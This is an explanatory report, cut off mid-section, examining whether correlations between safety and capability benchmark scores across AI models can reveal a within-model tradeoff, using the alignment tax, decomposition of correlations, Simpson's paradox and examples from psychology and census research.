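# Can comparisons across many models reveal whether safety trades off against capability?

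## The question and what counts as a tradeoff

AI developers and outside researchers test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for capability and safety. Capability is what a model can do, such as answer exam questions, write working software or complete a long task. Safety, as most of these tests treat it, is how reliably the model avoids harmful behaviour, for instance by refusing to help someone build a weapon. If making a model safer also makes it less capable, a company under competitive pressure has a reason to skimp on safety that it would not otherwise have.

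In an invented example, a model called Alder scores 60 out of 100 on capability and 70 on safety, while Birch, released a year later, scores 80 and 85. Birch is ahead on both, but these scores don't show that the two properties go together, or that either developer could make its model safer without losing capability. How much capability Birch would lose depends on how a version of Birch with more safety training would perform. The comparison doesn't include that version, and adding thirty more finished models wouldn't supply it.

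### Scores and correlations

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects. Any single benchmark tests a narrow range of abilities, so researchers who want one capability score per model combine several. Ren, Basart and colleagues did this in *Safetywashing* (2024), which examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from capability. They took the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread marks would not dominate the score. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most across the models, and took each model's value on that sum as its capability score. Llama-3 70B Instruct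 scored 4.58, and the far smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results, which is a fair reason to treat capability as a single quantity. But the number is relative to the models compared. Zero is their average, and a different set of models would change both the average and the weights.

A safety score is a result on a test of safe behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Many safety tests count failures, such as the proportion of attacks that succeed, so a lower figure is better. Ren and colleagues reversed these scores so that higher always means safer, and this report does the same.

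Which model counts as safer can depend on the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models go wrong, compiles public figures for ten models. With one attempt per attacker, GPT-5.3 scores as more robust than Llama 4, at 0.95 against 0.84. With a hundred attempts, Llama 4 scores higher, at 0.52 against 0.40, although both of these figures are estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, warns more broadly that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

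A correlation measures how closely two scores rise and fall together across a group. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's version, which looks only at rank order. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The formula, for groups without ties, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A value of 1 would mean identical orderings, 0 no consistent upward or downward relationship, and −1 exactly reversed orderings. Published correlations between safety and capability scores are often high. These are between-model correlations, which compare different models, each measured once, and don't track changes within any model.

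### How developers make a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step in two main stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the first, pretraining, as exposing the model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces an unrefined base model with broad knowledge. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the base model. They may train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). Most deliberate safety training happens in this stage. Developers then build the model into a product, where they can add other parts, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests.

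Along the way they save checkpoints, copies of the weights from which training can start again. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusually easy to study because the institute released its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger of the two sizes spent about 47 days in pretraining and related stages and about 9 days in post-training. The team trained its base models into one variant that reasons at length before it answers and another that answers directly. It also made a set of variants at the smaller size by applying reinforcement learning straight to the base. These variants share a base but differ in their later training. An outside researcher can start from the same base, change one ingredient of the later training and measure the effect, which nobody outside the company can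 do for most leading models.

### The frontier

With a fixed budget (chips, data, staff time) and a set of known methods, a developer could build many different models. Each is a point on a chart with capability on one axis and safety on the other. A point is dominated if another attainable point is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The points that are not dominated form the frontier. *SAHOO* (2026), a paper on AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, applies the same idea to task quality and alignment. On its frontier, any gain in quality requires more drift from the aligned starting behaviour.

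A tradeoff is a property of the frontier. It exists when, with resources and methods held fixed, a developer on the frontier can gain safety only by giving up some capability, or the reverse. If a single attainable model were the best on both scores, the frontier would be that one point and there would be no tradeoff. If the frontier holds two models with different scores, one must be more capable and the other safer. The practical question for a developer is then the slope of the frontier near where it currently operates, meaning how many points of capability it must give up to gain one more point of safety.

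Birch's published scores, 80 on capability and 85 on safety, don't show whether its developer had to trade one for the other. The developer might also have been able to produce a model with 83 on capability and 88 on safety. In that case, Birch was inside the frontier, and the company could have improved both. Alternatively, Birch might have been on the frontier, between a safer model with 76 on capability and 90 on safety and a more capable one with 84 and 78. Any further gain in safety would then have reduced capability.

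The comparison with Alder does not settle the question either. Alder may have been on its own frontier a year earlier, with a neighbour at 57 and 76. In that case, both developers faced a real tradeoff when they chose, and Birch still beats Alder on both scores because a year of larger budgets and better methods pushed the whole frontier outward. If frontiers slope downward and also move outward, we would expect joint gains over time, so such gains cannot refute a tradeoff.

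The opposite mistake is to assume that an observed loss is unavoidable. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) studies how training a model towards one value disturbs its others. It compares two training methods on a Qwen model, with six checkpoints for each. One is supervised fine-tuning, and the other is direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers with one marked as better. The two methods produced separate frontiers in different regions of the chart, so someone who had run only one could have mistaken its frontier for the limit of what is possible. The losses in this study are in other values, not in capability, but the same reasoning applies.

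*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) is closer to the present question. Its method applies safety training only to selected parts of the network and corrects for conflicting updates. In every model tested, this combination gave a better safety-utility frontier than ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network. The correction mattered most in the parts where training was most likely to harm general ability. When those parts of a Mistral model were trained, its MMLU score was 27.78% without the correction, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 51.43% with it. A reader who saw only the lower score could easily have blamed safety itself for a loss that came largely from the training method.

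### Forecast, cost and limit

People who ask whether safety trades off against capability may mean any of three questions, and each needs a different kind of data.

Some people want to forecast whether the next, more capable model will also score as safer. Scores from many existing models are the right data for this, provided that the next model is developed under much the same industry conditions as the earlier ones. The forecaster does not need to know why capability and safety scores rise together. For example, richer companies may buy more computing power and also hire more safety staff. The forecast would then work as long as companies kept doing both, but it would fail for a developer that bought the computing power without hiring the staff.

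Others want to know how much capability a particular model would lose if it were given safety training. This is a causal question about one model, and the data needed to answer it do not exist until someone trains the second version. Ulurmak and Kurban insist that claims about what would have happened need stronger designs than a comparison of different systems at one point in time. They recommend varying one defined intervention while holding the base model, data access and test procedure as constant as feasible. Even then, the result applies only to that intervention on that model, and more of the same intervention or a different model family may produce a different result.

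The hardest question is whether there is a limit that no method can pass. Each trained model shows that one combination of safety and capability is attainable, so a large collection of models maps part of the attainable region, and the true frontier lies at the edge of that part or somewhere beyond it. No number of failed recipes can establish a limit, because the next one might succeed and refute it. Proving a limit for all methods would take a theoretical argument, which the empirical literature rarely offers. Ulurmak and Kurban propose an "Alignment Trilemma" between optimising a measured objective well, choosing an objective that reflects the real goal, and getting results that hold up in new conditions. They present it as a checklist for engineers and say that a method can improve all three, so it is not an impossibility result, despite its name. When an experimental paper draws a frontier,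 it is normally the frontier of the methods tested.

These three questions can have different answers without contradiction. Birch's successor may well beat Birch on both scores. Further safety training may still lower Birch's capability score by three points, and an untried training recipe may avoid that loss. Correlations between models are direct evidence for the forecast about Birch's successor, but they are only weak evidence on the other two questions, and only with further assumptions.

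### What "the same model" can mean

To measure the cost of safety one has to compare a model with itself, and researchers do this in three different senses.

The narrowest comparison keeps the model's weights fixed and changes only settings, such as its standing instructions, how long it may reason, or how strict the filter around it is. These experiments are cheap, and anyone with access to the model can repeat them. They measure what a user or operator gives up by choosing a more cautious setting, but not what was given up in the training that produced the weights.

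In a wider sense, a tradeoff is a gap in capability between two copies of one checkpoint that are trained further, one with safety training and one without. The copies share everything up to that checkpoint, so differences in pretraining data, size or design cannot explain the gap. But the comparison only tests safety training that begins after the checkpoint. If safety training reduces capability mainly because it comes late and overwrites earlier learning, the comparison will show the loss but not that starting earlier would have avoided it.

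The widest sense holds only the budget constant. A developer spends the same computing power and effort on a different recipe, possibly from the start of training, and the resulting model may share no weights with the original. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic documents to the training mix to shape the model's later behaviour, and reports a marginal effect on general capabilities. This sense is the closest of the three to the definition of a tradeoff, which also holds resources fixed and lets the recipe vary. It is also expensive to test. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the computing for their larger reasoning model cost about $2.75 million, at $2 per chip-hour. A second full run would roughly double that, whereas a fork after pretraining repeats only the last 9 of about 56 days.

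### The alignment tax

The capability that a model loses through safety training, measured against the same model without it, is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. The earliest use in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is from a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score on the same tests afterwards. A model that falls from 80 to 77 has a tax of 3, and one that rises from 80 to 81 has a tax of −1. The figure depends on the starting point. Their formula starts from a pretrained model, but their experiments start from "Instruct" versions of Qwen and Llama, which had already been through post-training, so the results measure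 the tax from an additional round. Their method targets interference between safety updates and earlier learning, but they name other possible contributors to the loss, including the choice of data, badly calibrated refusals and the sensitivity of the benchmarks.

Some definitions of the safety tax assume that a tradeoff exists. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the phenomenon that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance, which rules out a tax of zero by definition. Ulurmak and Kurban read the evidence as a reason to measure safety and usefulness together, without assuming that a loss is unavoidable. This use of the term is better because it leaves open how large the tax is, and even whether it is negative.

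In a broader sense, the tax covers everything a developer gives up for an aligned system, including time. The LessWrong entry *alignment tax* places real cases between two extremes: "No Tax", where aligning a system loses no performance, and "Max Tax", where it loses all of it. *aligning adds time*, a proposition on the Alignment Forum for readers to vote on, compares a careful project with one that cuts every corner, given the same ideas and similar computing resources. It holds that the careful project would typically take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. Alignment could therefore add a lot of development time without lowering a model's score on any benchmark.

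Even in the narrow sense, a tax is different from a tradeoff. A positive tax may come from a poor recipe, and a better one could avoid it. If the tax is zero, the model may simply have started well inside the frontier, where safety could improve without any loss of capability. Further gains in safety could still reduce capability.

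## Why the correlation across models can differ from the effect within one

Three hypothetical developers, Cedar, Elm and Fir, each train one base model and release it in three versions that differ only in how much safety training they had. The table gives each version's capability score, then its safety score, both out of 100.

| Developer | Light safety training | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
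| Cedar | 50 / 40 | 45 / 45 | 40 / 50 |
| Elm | 70 / 60 | 65 / 65 | 60 / 70 |
| Fir | 90 / 80 | 85 / 85 | 80 / 90 |

Across all nine models, the Pearson correlation between capability and safety scores is +0.88. Within each developer's three versions it is −1, because every five-point gain in safety lowers capability by five points. Someone who saw only the three medium versions would find a correlation of +1 and could not detect this tradeoff from their six scores.

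### Splitting the correlation

Statisticians can split a correlation like the +0.88 into a part that comes from differences between groups and a part that comes from differences inside them:

r = ηx·ηy·rB + √(1−ηx²)·√(1−ηy²)·rW

Here x is capability, y is safety, and each developer's models form a group. The symbols mean the following:

- r is the correlation across all the models, ignoring the groups.
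- rB is the correlation between the groups' averages.
- rW is the correlation between the models' deviations from their own group's average, pooled over all groups.
- ηx² is the share of the variance in capability that lies between groups, and 1−ηx² is the share that lies inside them. ηy² is the same for safety.

Quantargo's documentation for *waba*, a routine that computes these quantities, traces the split to Robinson (1950) and Dansereau, Alutto and Yammarino (1984). For both scores in the example, the variance of the three developer averages is 266.7 and the variance of the deviations is 16.7. About 94% of the variance is therefore between developers, and r = 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × (−1) = 0.88.

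The two parts can disagree because they measure the same score against different averages. *Intra-individual versus inter-individual correlation* (Hamaker and Hoekstra, 2025) explains this for repeated measurements of people. Fir's heavily trained version, for example, scores 80 on capability. That score enters the correlation across models as 15 points above the average of all nine models, but it enters the correlation within Fir as 5 points below Fir's own average.

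rB does not determine the sign of rW. If Fir added ten points to both scores of all its models, its averages would change, but its models' deviations from those averages would not. By moving the three groups around the chart in this way, we could give rB any value from −1 to 1 while rW stayed at −1. We could also rotate each group around its own average, so that safety and capability rose together within it, without changing rB.

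The total correlation, r, is also little help in finding rW, because the same r can arise whether rW is negative or positive. Suppose that 80% of the variance on both scores lies between groups. Then r is 0.62 both when rB is 0.9 and rW is −0.5 (0.72 − 0.10) and when rB is 0.7 and rW is +0.3 (0.56 + 0.06).

r does settle the sign of rW in one case, when r is larger than ηx·ηy. Since rB cannot exceed 1, the between-group part cannot exceed ηx·ηy, so the rest must come from a positive rW. If 80% of the variance is between groups, a total correlation of 0.9 means rW is at least 0.5. If 94% is between groups, r has to be above 0.94 to rule out a negative rW. The more the groups differ, the closer to 1 the correlation has to be. To apply the test, an analyst also needs several versions from each group to estimate how much of the variance is between groups.

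Most comparisons of AI models include each model once, in the version that its developer chose to release. Each model is then a group whose members are all the versions that the developer could have made, and the data contain only one of them. An analyst can therefore calculate r but none of the four quantities on the right of the formula. Bliard, Martin and colleagues, in *Detecting context-dependence in the expression of life history tradeoffs*, face the same problem with wild animals that researchers measured only once. They use the same equation and advise judging the risk of error from what is already known about how much each trait varies within an animal. If finished AI models differ from one another far more than the versions of any one model do, which seems likely for capability, r will be close to rB and rW will have little effect on it.

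Hamaker's *cross sectional correlation* gives numerical examples of two properties of the formula. First, the two weights need not add up to 1. If 10% of the variance in one variable and 90% of the variance in the other lies between people, each weight is 0.3. A between-person correlation of 0.5 and a within-person correlation of 0.32 then produce a total correlation of 0.246, which is lower than either. Second, rW gives more weight to groups that vary more, so it can differ from the average of the correlations inside each group. In another example, half of the people have a correlation of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. The average is 0.5, but rW is 0.32 because the people with the weaker correlation have four times the variance. An AI developer whose versions differ widely would dominate rW in the same way.

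The total correlation can also hide the correlation between groups. *Performing within and between analysis (WABA) in Stata* (Spieß, 2009) splits the correlation between negotiation and satisfaction in an example data set of 40 people in 20 pairs. The total correlation is 0.76, but the pairs' averages correlate at −0.20 and the deviations within pairs at 0.84. Only about 8% of the variance lies between pairs, so the negative correlation has little effect on the total.

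### Simpson's paradox

Simpson's paradox occurs when a relationship in a whole population has the opposite sign in every one of its subgroups. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, illustrate it with simplified figures for graduate admissions at Berkeley. In their example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied, and 84% of the men and 78% of the women got in. Yet one faculty accepted 97% of its female applicants and 91% of its male ones, and the other accepted 33% of the women and 20% of the men. Men had the higher overall rate because 900 of them applied to the first faculty, which was much easier to get into, compared with 700 of the women.

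In the table of nine models, the developer corresponds to the faculty. The developer strongly affects both of a model's scores, and this hides the effect of safety training within each row.

Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation in which about 1.7% of randomly generated tables like Berkeley's showed a full reversal. That is more than most researchers would guess, but still uncommon, so we need a reason to expect a reversal in AI models. That reason has to be a mechanism that pushes the two correlations in opposite directions, such as a shared budget.

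Splitting the data by group does not settle what causes what, either. Kievit and colleagues point out that the Berkeley figures, even when split by faculty, are compatible with bias against women and with bias against men, depending on what else is assumed. For some causal structures, splitting the data creates a misleading association where there was none. They advise anyone who wants to know the effect within an individual to intervene on individuals, because a positive correlation between people is compatible with every possible result of the intervention, including a decrease.

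### One budget with two uses

von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle (2020), in *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, give the main theoretical reason why correlations between and within people diverge: two kinds of performance depend on the same resource. People with more of it do better at both, while each person still has to divide what they have. The biologists van Noordwijk and de Jong worked this out for animals in 1986. Beckerman, de Roij and colleagues (2013), in *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites*, call the result the Y model. Resources come in through the stem of the Y, as food for example, and divide between two arms, such as growth and offspring.

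The model carries over to AI developers in a few lines. A developer has resources R and gives a share a of them to safety and the rest to capability. Its scores are then

S = aR and C = (1−a)R.

The two scores always add up to R. If every developer has the same R, each extra point of safety means one less point of capability, and the correlation across developers is −1. If R differs, one developer can score higher than another on both. For example, if two developers each give 20% of their budget to safety, the one with 60 units gets 12 for safety and 48 for capability, while the one with 140 units gets 28 and 112. But if either moved another 5% of its budget to safety, it would lose as much capability as it gained in safety, 3 points for the smaller budget and 7 for the larger.

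The correlation between S and C across developers has the same sign as their covariance, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The budgets have mean μR and standard deviation σR, and the safety shares have mean μa and standard deviation σa. We assume that a developer's share is independent of its budget.

1. The product SC is a(1−a)R². Because a and R are independent, its average is the average of a(1−a) times the average of R².
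2. The average of a(1−a) is μa(1−μa) − σa², and the average of R² is μR² + σR².
3. The product of the two averages is μa(1−μa)μR².
4. Subtracting it leaves Cov(S,C) = μa(1−μa)σR² − σa²(μR² + σR²).

The first term grows with the differences in budget and raises the correlation, while the second grows with the differences in how developers divide their budgets and lowers it.

Suppose budgets average 100, and the safety share averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the budgets have a standard deviation of 40, the first term is 256 and the second is 29, so the covariance is 227. S then has a standard deviation of about 9.6 and C of about 32.4, and the correlation is +0.73. If the budgets have a standard deviation of 10, the terms are 16 and 25.25, the covariance is −9.25, and the correlation is −0.18. In both cases, every developer faces the same one-for-one tradeoff between S and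 C.

With these shares, the sign of the correlation flips when the standard deviation of the budgets reaches about 12.6, or 12.6% of the average budget. That is about half the percentage variation in the safety shares, whose standard deviation is 25% of their mean. Such small differences in budget are enough because safety gets a small part of the budget. Raising its share from 0.20 to 0.25 increases safety by a quarter but reduces capability by only a sixteenth. Comparing percentage variation is therefore not enough to apply Beckerman and colleagues' summary of the Y model, which says that a tradeoff is visible only when allocation (here, the shares) varies more than acquisition (the budgets).

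The share of the budget spent on safety may also depend on the budget's size, and then the correlation can take almost any value. Suppose three developers with budgets of 60, 100 and 140 give 40%, 20% and 10% to safety. Their safety scores are 24, 20 and 14, and their capability scores are 36, 80 and 126. The correlation is close to −1, which happens to have the right sign, but a reader would conclude from these scores that gaining 90 points of capability lowers safety by only 10 points. Each developer actually loses one point of safety for every point of capability it gains within its budget.

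A correlation of zero is no more conclusive. In an artificial example of typing speed and accuracy, von Oertzen and colleagues set the correlation at +0.5 between typists and −0.5 within each typist, with equal variances. When they combine the two, the overall correlation is zero.

### Ecological fallacy and ergodicity

The usual comparison of models doesn't commit the ecological fallacy in the original sense of the term, though readers who know some statistics may use it for inferring an effect within one model from a correlation across models. The fallacy is to draw conclusions about individuals from the averages of groups. Robinson showed in 1950 that a correlation between averages for US states could have the opposite sign from the correlation among the people living in them. In the usual comparison of models, each data point is a single model measured once, not a group average.

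The literal case arises when an analyst averages the scores of each model family, correlates the averages, and applies the result to single models. Haslbeck and Epskamp also show, in *Observed correlations between person-means depend on within-person correlations*, that the correlation between observed averages partly reflects the correlation within each unit, because an average over a few models still contains some of their individual deviations. Suppose the families' true averages are uncorrelated, scores vary as much within families as between them, and the correlation within families is −0.8. The observed averages would then correlate at −0.27 with two models per family and at −0.07 with ten.

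In *Ecological fallacy*, Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025) use the term more broadly, for any conclusion about what happens within an individual that is based on differences across a population. If 20% of adults smoke, it does not follow that each adult smokes 20% of the time. This broader sense does cover AI models, since the error is inferring a change within one unit from differences between units.

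It is safe to infer a correlation within one individual from a correlation across individuals if the process is ergodic. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, give two conditions for this. The process must be stationary, meaning that its averages, variances and correlations do not change over time, and homogeneous, meaning that they are the same for every individual. When both conditions hold, measuring many people at one moment gives the same statistics as measuring one person at many moments.

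Homogeneity includes equal averages, which people overlook. In one of Hamaker and Schuurman's illustrations, a researcher finds that alcohol lowers anxiety by the same amount in everyone he follows, and concludes that he has found a general law. He then surveys a large group on one evening and finds that those who drank more were more anxious. This can happen even though a drink has the same effect on everyone, because people differ in their usual levels of drinking and anxiety. Similarly, safety training lowers capability by exactly the same amount for Cedar, Elm and Fir, but the correlation across their models still has the wrong sign, only because their averages differ.

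For a language model, the versions its developer could make take the place of moments in time. Stationarity would then require safety training to have the same effect no matter how much of it the model has already had. If only later rounds reduce capability, stationarity fails too.

Von Oertzen and colleagues note that nobody can fully test strict ergodicity in people, because that would mean observing the same person at the same moment several times. AI researchers have an advantage here because they can copy a checkpoint exactly and train each copy differently.

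### When the correlation would show the effect

Comparisons between units can show causes, as medical trials do by comparing different people. *These are not the effects you are looking for* (Rohrer and Murayama, 2023) explains why. Each unit has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and the effect on that unit is the difference between them. Nobody observes both. But if the treated and untreated groups are exchangeable, meaning that their potential outcomes do not differ systematically, the difference between the groups' averages equals the average of the individual effects. Random assignment makes the groups exchangeable.

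Suppose that an extra round of safety training lowers any model's capability score by 3 points. Ten rich developers each have a model that scores 90 without the training and 87 with it, and ten poor developers each have a model that scores 60 without it and 57 with it. If eight of the rich developers and two of the poor ones choose the training, the trained models average 81 and the untrained ones 66, so the training appears to add 15 points. If a lottery instead assigned the training to five rich developers and five poor ones, the trained models would average 72 and the untrained ones 75, showing the true loss of 3 points.

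Safety training is not randomly assigned to AI developers. The correlation across their models would show the effect within one model only if the developers had equal resources, their safety effort were unrelated to anything else that affects the scores, and they were all on the same frontier.

The condition that models have equal resources is the easiest to check, and it is far from met. The 26 chat models that Ren and colleagues compared include one with 70 billion weights and another with half a billion, and size strongly affects the resources needed for training. In the numerical example above, a standard deviation of 12.6% of the average budget was enough to hide the tradeoff. Comparing only models of similar size and date would help, but the remaining small differences in budget might still hide it.

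The second condition requires safety effort to be almost as random as in the lottery. But a developer decides how much to spend on safety in the same meetings, and for some of the same reasons, as it decides about data, staff and release dates, so safety effort is probably related to at least some of these. The condition is also harder to check than the first, because an analyst can look up a model's size but can only guess at what else a careful developer does well.

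The third condition fails if some developers know better methods than others. Let e be how efficiently a developer turns resources into results, so that S = eaR and C = e(1−a)R. Then eR replaces R throughout the derivation. If all budgets were 100 and efficiency had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the correlation would again be +0.73, so equal spending is not enough to reveal the tradeoff. Differences in efficiency can be large. For example, the correction to the training method preserved much of the Mistral model's general ability, which puts developers that know of it on a different frontier from those that don't.

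Even if all three conditions held, the answer would be an average over the developers, and the loss of capability for any one of them could be larger or smaller. A correlation also has no units, so an analyst who wants to know how much capability is lost for each point of safety needs the slope. If a new test halved every safety score, the correlation would stay the same, but each point of safety would then correspond to twice as large a loss of capability.

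Following one model over time removes some of these problems but not all. Rohrer and Murayama explain that comparing a unit with itself removes the influence of anything stable about it, even if nobody has measured it. Factors that change along the way can still distort the comparison. If the second version of a model had more safety training than the first and also better data, both of its scores may rise, and the comparison cannot separate the two causes. A comparison over time can also miss a real effect if safety effort hardly varied during the period or if its consequences take longer to appear. Rohrer and Murayama conclude that such data are neither necessary nor sufficient for finding causes, though often very helpful.

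### Where the single budget may be the wrong model

The resource model shows that safety and capability can be highly correlated across developers even if each developer faces a strict tradeoff between them. It does not show that AI developers face this tradeoff, because it assumes one by making safety and capability compete for the same resources.

Safety work might itself raise capability. For example, training a model to follow instructions precisely could help it both complete tasks and obey a rule against harmful ones. Suppose each unit of safety work adds k units of capability, so that C = (1−a)R + kaR. A developer that moves one unit of work from capability to safety then changes its model's capability by k − 1. The table keeps the other numbers from the earlier example.

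| k | Change in capability per unit moved to safety | Correlation if budgets have a standard deviation of 40 | Correlation if it is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | +0.73 | −0.18 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.79 | +0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.83 | +0.37 |
| 1.5 | +0.5 | +0.86 | +0.57 |

When budgets differ a lot, the correlation moves only from 0.73 to 0.86 while the effect within a developer goes from a full loss to a clear gain. With a few dozen models and noisy tests, an analyst could hardly tell these cases apart, so a high correlation is very weak evidence for or against a tradeoff. When budgets are nearly equal, the correlation changes much more with k, but it is still slightly positive at k = 0.5, where each unit of safety lowers capability by half a unit.

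In *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor*, Naefgen and Gaschler (2022) draw a related distinction between resources and common factors in mental abilities. A resource used for one task is unavailable for another. A common factor, such as a good strategy, helps with both tasks and is not used up. For example, aircraft inspectors became both faster and more accurate once they had clear boundaries for their search. Naefgen and Gaschler propose telling the two apart by the correlation within a person, which should be negative for a resource and positive for a common factor. Both can operate at once, as when a person learns to divide a fixed resource more efficiently. The test also only works if the resource stays roughly fixed during data collection. AI budgets often grow between one model and the next, so a company's successive releases could improve on both safety and capability scores even if every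 chip used for one was unavailable for the other.

Companies may also divide their resources among more than safety and capability. Bliard and colleagues point out that animals usually divide their resources among many traits, so some pairs of traits need not be negatively correlated. An AI company also spends money on speed, price and product features. Suppose two companies each have a budget of 100 and give safety 20% of what is left after product work. The first spends 50 on its product, leaving 10 for safety and 40 for capability. The second spends 20, leaving 16 for safety and 64 for capability. Both face the same tradeoff between safety and capability, but the second scores higher on both because it spent less on its product, which neither score measures.

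In other respects, safety and capability may not draw on the same budget. For example, people can write a filter for harmful requests without taking chips from the training run. Conversely, safety training can reduce capability even if it costs almost nothing, because it can interfere with earlier learning, which the method of Sun and colleagues tries to prevent. A larger budget would not automatically remove this loss. The budget could still explain why a rich developer's model beats a poor one's on both scores, but it would not show how much capability either model loses in safety training.

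## What other sciences found when they measured both

In several sciences, researchers have measured the same relationship at two levels, such as across states and across people, or across people and within each person. The results at the two levels range from having opposite signs to agreeing closely.

### Literacy and foreign birth

The classic case is the sociologist W. S. Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used the 1930 US census to correlate foreign birth with illiteracy. Among the country's 97 million residents aged ten or over, about 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the country, a correlation of +0.118 across individuals. Robinson then correlated the percentage of immigrants in each of the 48 states with the percentage of illiterate people there, and got −0.526. When he merged the states into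 nine larger divisions, the correlation was −0.619. Places with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, even though immigrants were about three times as likely to be illiterate. In 2011 Manfred te Grotenhuis and colleagues found that Robinson had used the wrong figures for the states, but the corrected correlation is still negative, at −0.46.

The signs differed because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Suppose that immigrants make up 20% of one state and 2% of another. In the first state, 8% of immigrants and 2% of natives are illiterate, and in the second, 12% of immigrants and 8% of natives are. Immigrants are less literate than natives in both states, but the state with the larger share of immigrants has the lower overall illiteracy rate, 3.2% compared with 8.1%. A researcher could not learn this from the state totals alone,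 because the first state would have the same totals if every illiterate resident were native-born.

Robinson did the same calculation for illiteracy and being Black. The correlation had the same sign at every level, but it rose from 0.203 across individuals to 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the nine divisions. He showed that merging small areas into larger ones generally strengthens the correlation, and concluded that correlations between areas cannot substitute for correlations between individuals. An analyst who averaged safety and capability scores by developer could inflate their correlation in the same way.

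Robinson counted each person once, so neither level of his analysis measures what happens when one person changes. *Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) found further problems with correlations across individuals by reanalysing the same census with a model that covered individuals and states together. The mix of residents could not explain the large differences in illiteracy between states, and school segregation laws had strong effects, especially on Black residents. Once the model allowed for differences between states, race and birthplace had considerably weaker associations with illiteracy among individuals. The team did not dispute Robinson's calculations, according to Harvard Medical School, but warned against an "individualistic fallacy", in which researchers study individuals and ignore the places where they live.

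### Typing, mood and worry

Psychologists often explain the difference between the two levels with Hamaker's example of typing. Experienced typists are faster and more accurate than beginners, so across people, higher speed goes with fewer errors. But each person makes more errors when typing faster than usual. An expert might type 90 words a minute with 1% errors and a beginner 30 with 4%, but the beginner would make even more errors by speeding up.

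Naefgen and Gaschler offer the example as an illustration of what studies might find. The within-person half has good support from other tasks, since psychologists have known for over a century that people tend to decide less accurately when they decide faster.

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, compared correlations within people with correlations between people, using data from six earlier studies. In the first, 78 people, some with anxiety or depression and some healthy, rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days. Fisher and colleagues calculated the within-person correlations from each person's ratings over time. For the between-person correlations, they took one set of ratings from each person, correlated them across the group, and repeated this for 78 different occasions. They treated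 the other samples in much the same way. The table gives the averages.

| Measures | Between people | Within people |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| Positive and negative mood, people with personality disorders | 0.01 | 0.05 |
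| Positive and negative mood, people with depression | −0.26 | −0.33 |
| Positive and negative mood, people in a mindfulness trial | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| Positive and negative mood (low arousal), Dutch volunteers | −0.66 | −0.46 |
| Positive and negative mood (high arousal), Dutch volunteers | −0.43 | −0.39 |

None of the nine averages changed sign. Fisher and colleagues judged that four agreed, all for positive and negative mood, and five disagreed. The heart measures look close in the table, but their within-person correlation shrank to −0.18 after the researchers removed the influence of earlier measurements on later ones.

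Individuals differed far more than the averages suggest. The within-person correlation between depressed mood and worry ranged from −0.11 for one person to 0.89 for another. Fisher and colleagues emphasise that correlations varied two to four times as much between people as between group snapshots, but every snapshot contained the same people, so the snapshots were bound to resemble one another. It is more informative to compare the variation between people with what chance would produce. With about 130 ratings per person, chance would give the correlation between mood and worry a standard deviation of roughly 0.07, and the observed value was 0.22. Most of the variation between people therefore seems to be real, and even a correct average would be a poor guide to any one of them.

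A measure can also predict differences between people but fail to track changes within them. *The relationship between linguistic expression in blog content and symptoms of depression* describes models that estimated bloggers' symptoms from their writing. The estimates correlated positively with symptoms across people. Within individual bloggers over time, the correlations were scattered around zero, and for anxiety the average was negative among people with at least ten assessments.

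### Reproduction and survival

Biology has the closest parallel to the question about AI models, because life-history theory predicts a tradeoff that experiments can test. The theory deals with growth, reproduction and survival. It follows the same reasoning as the Y model and predicts that an animal that puts more into its young will survive less well.

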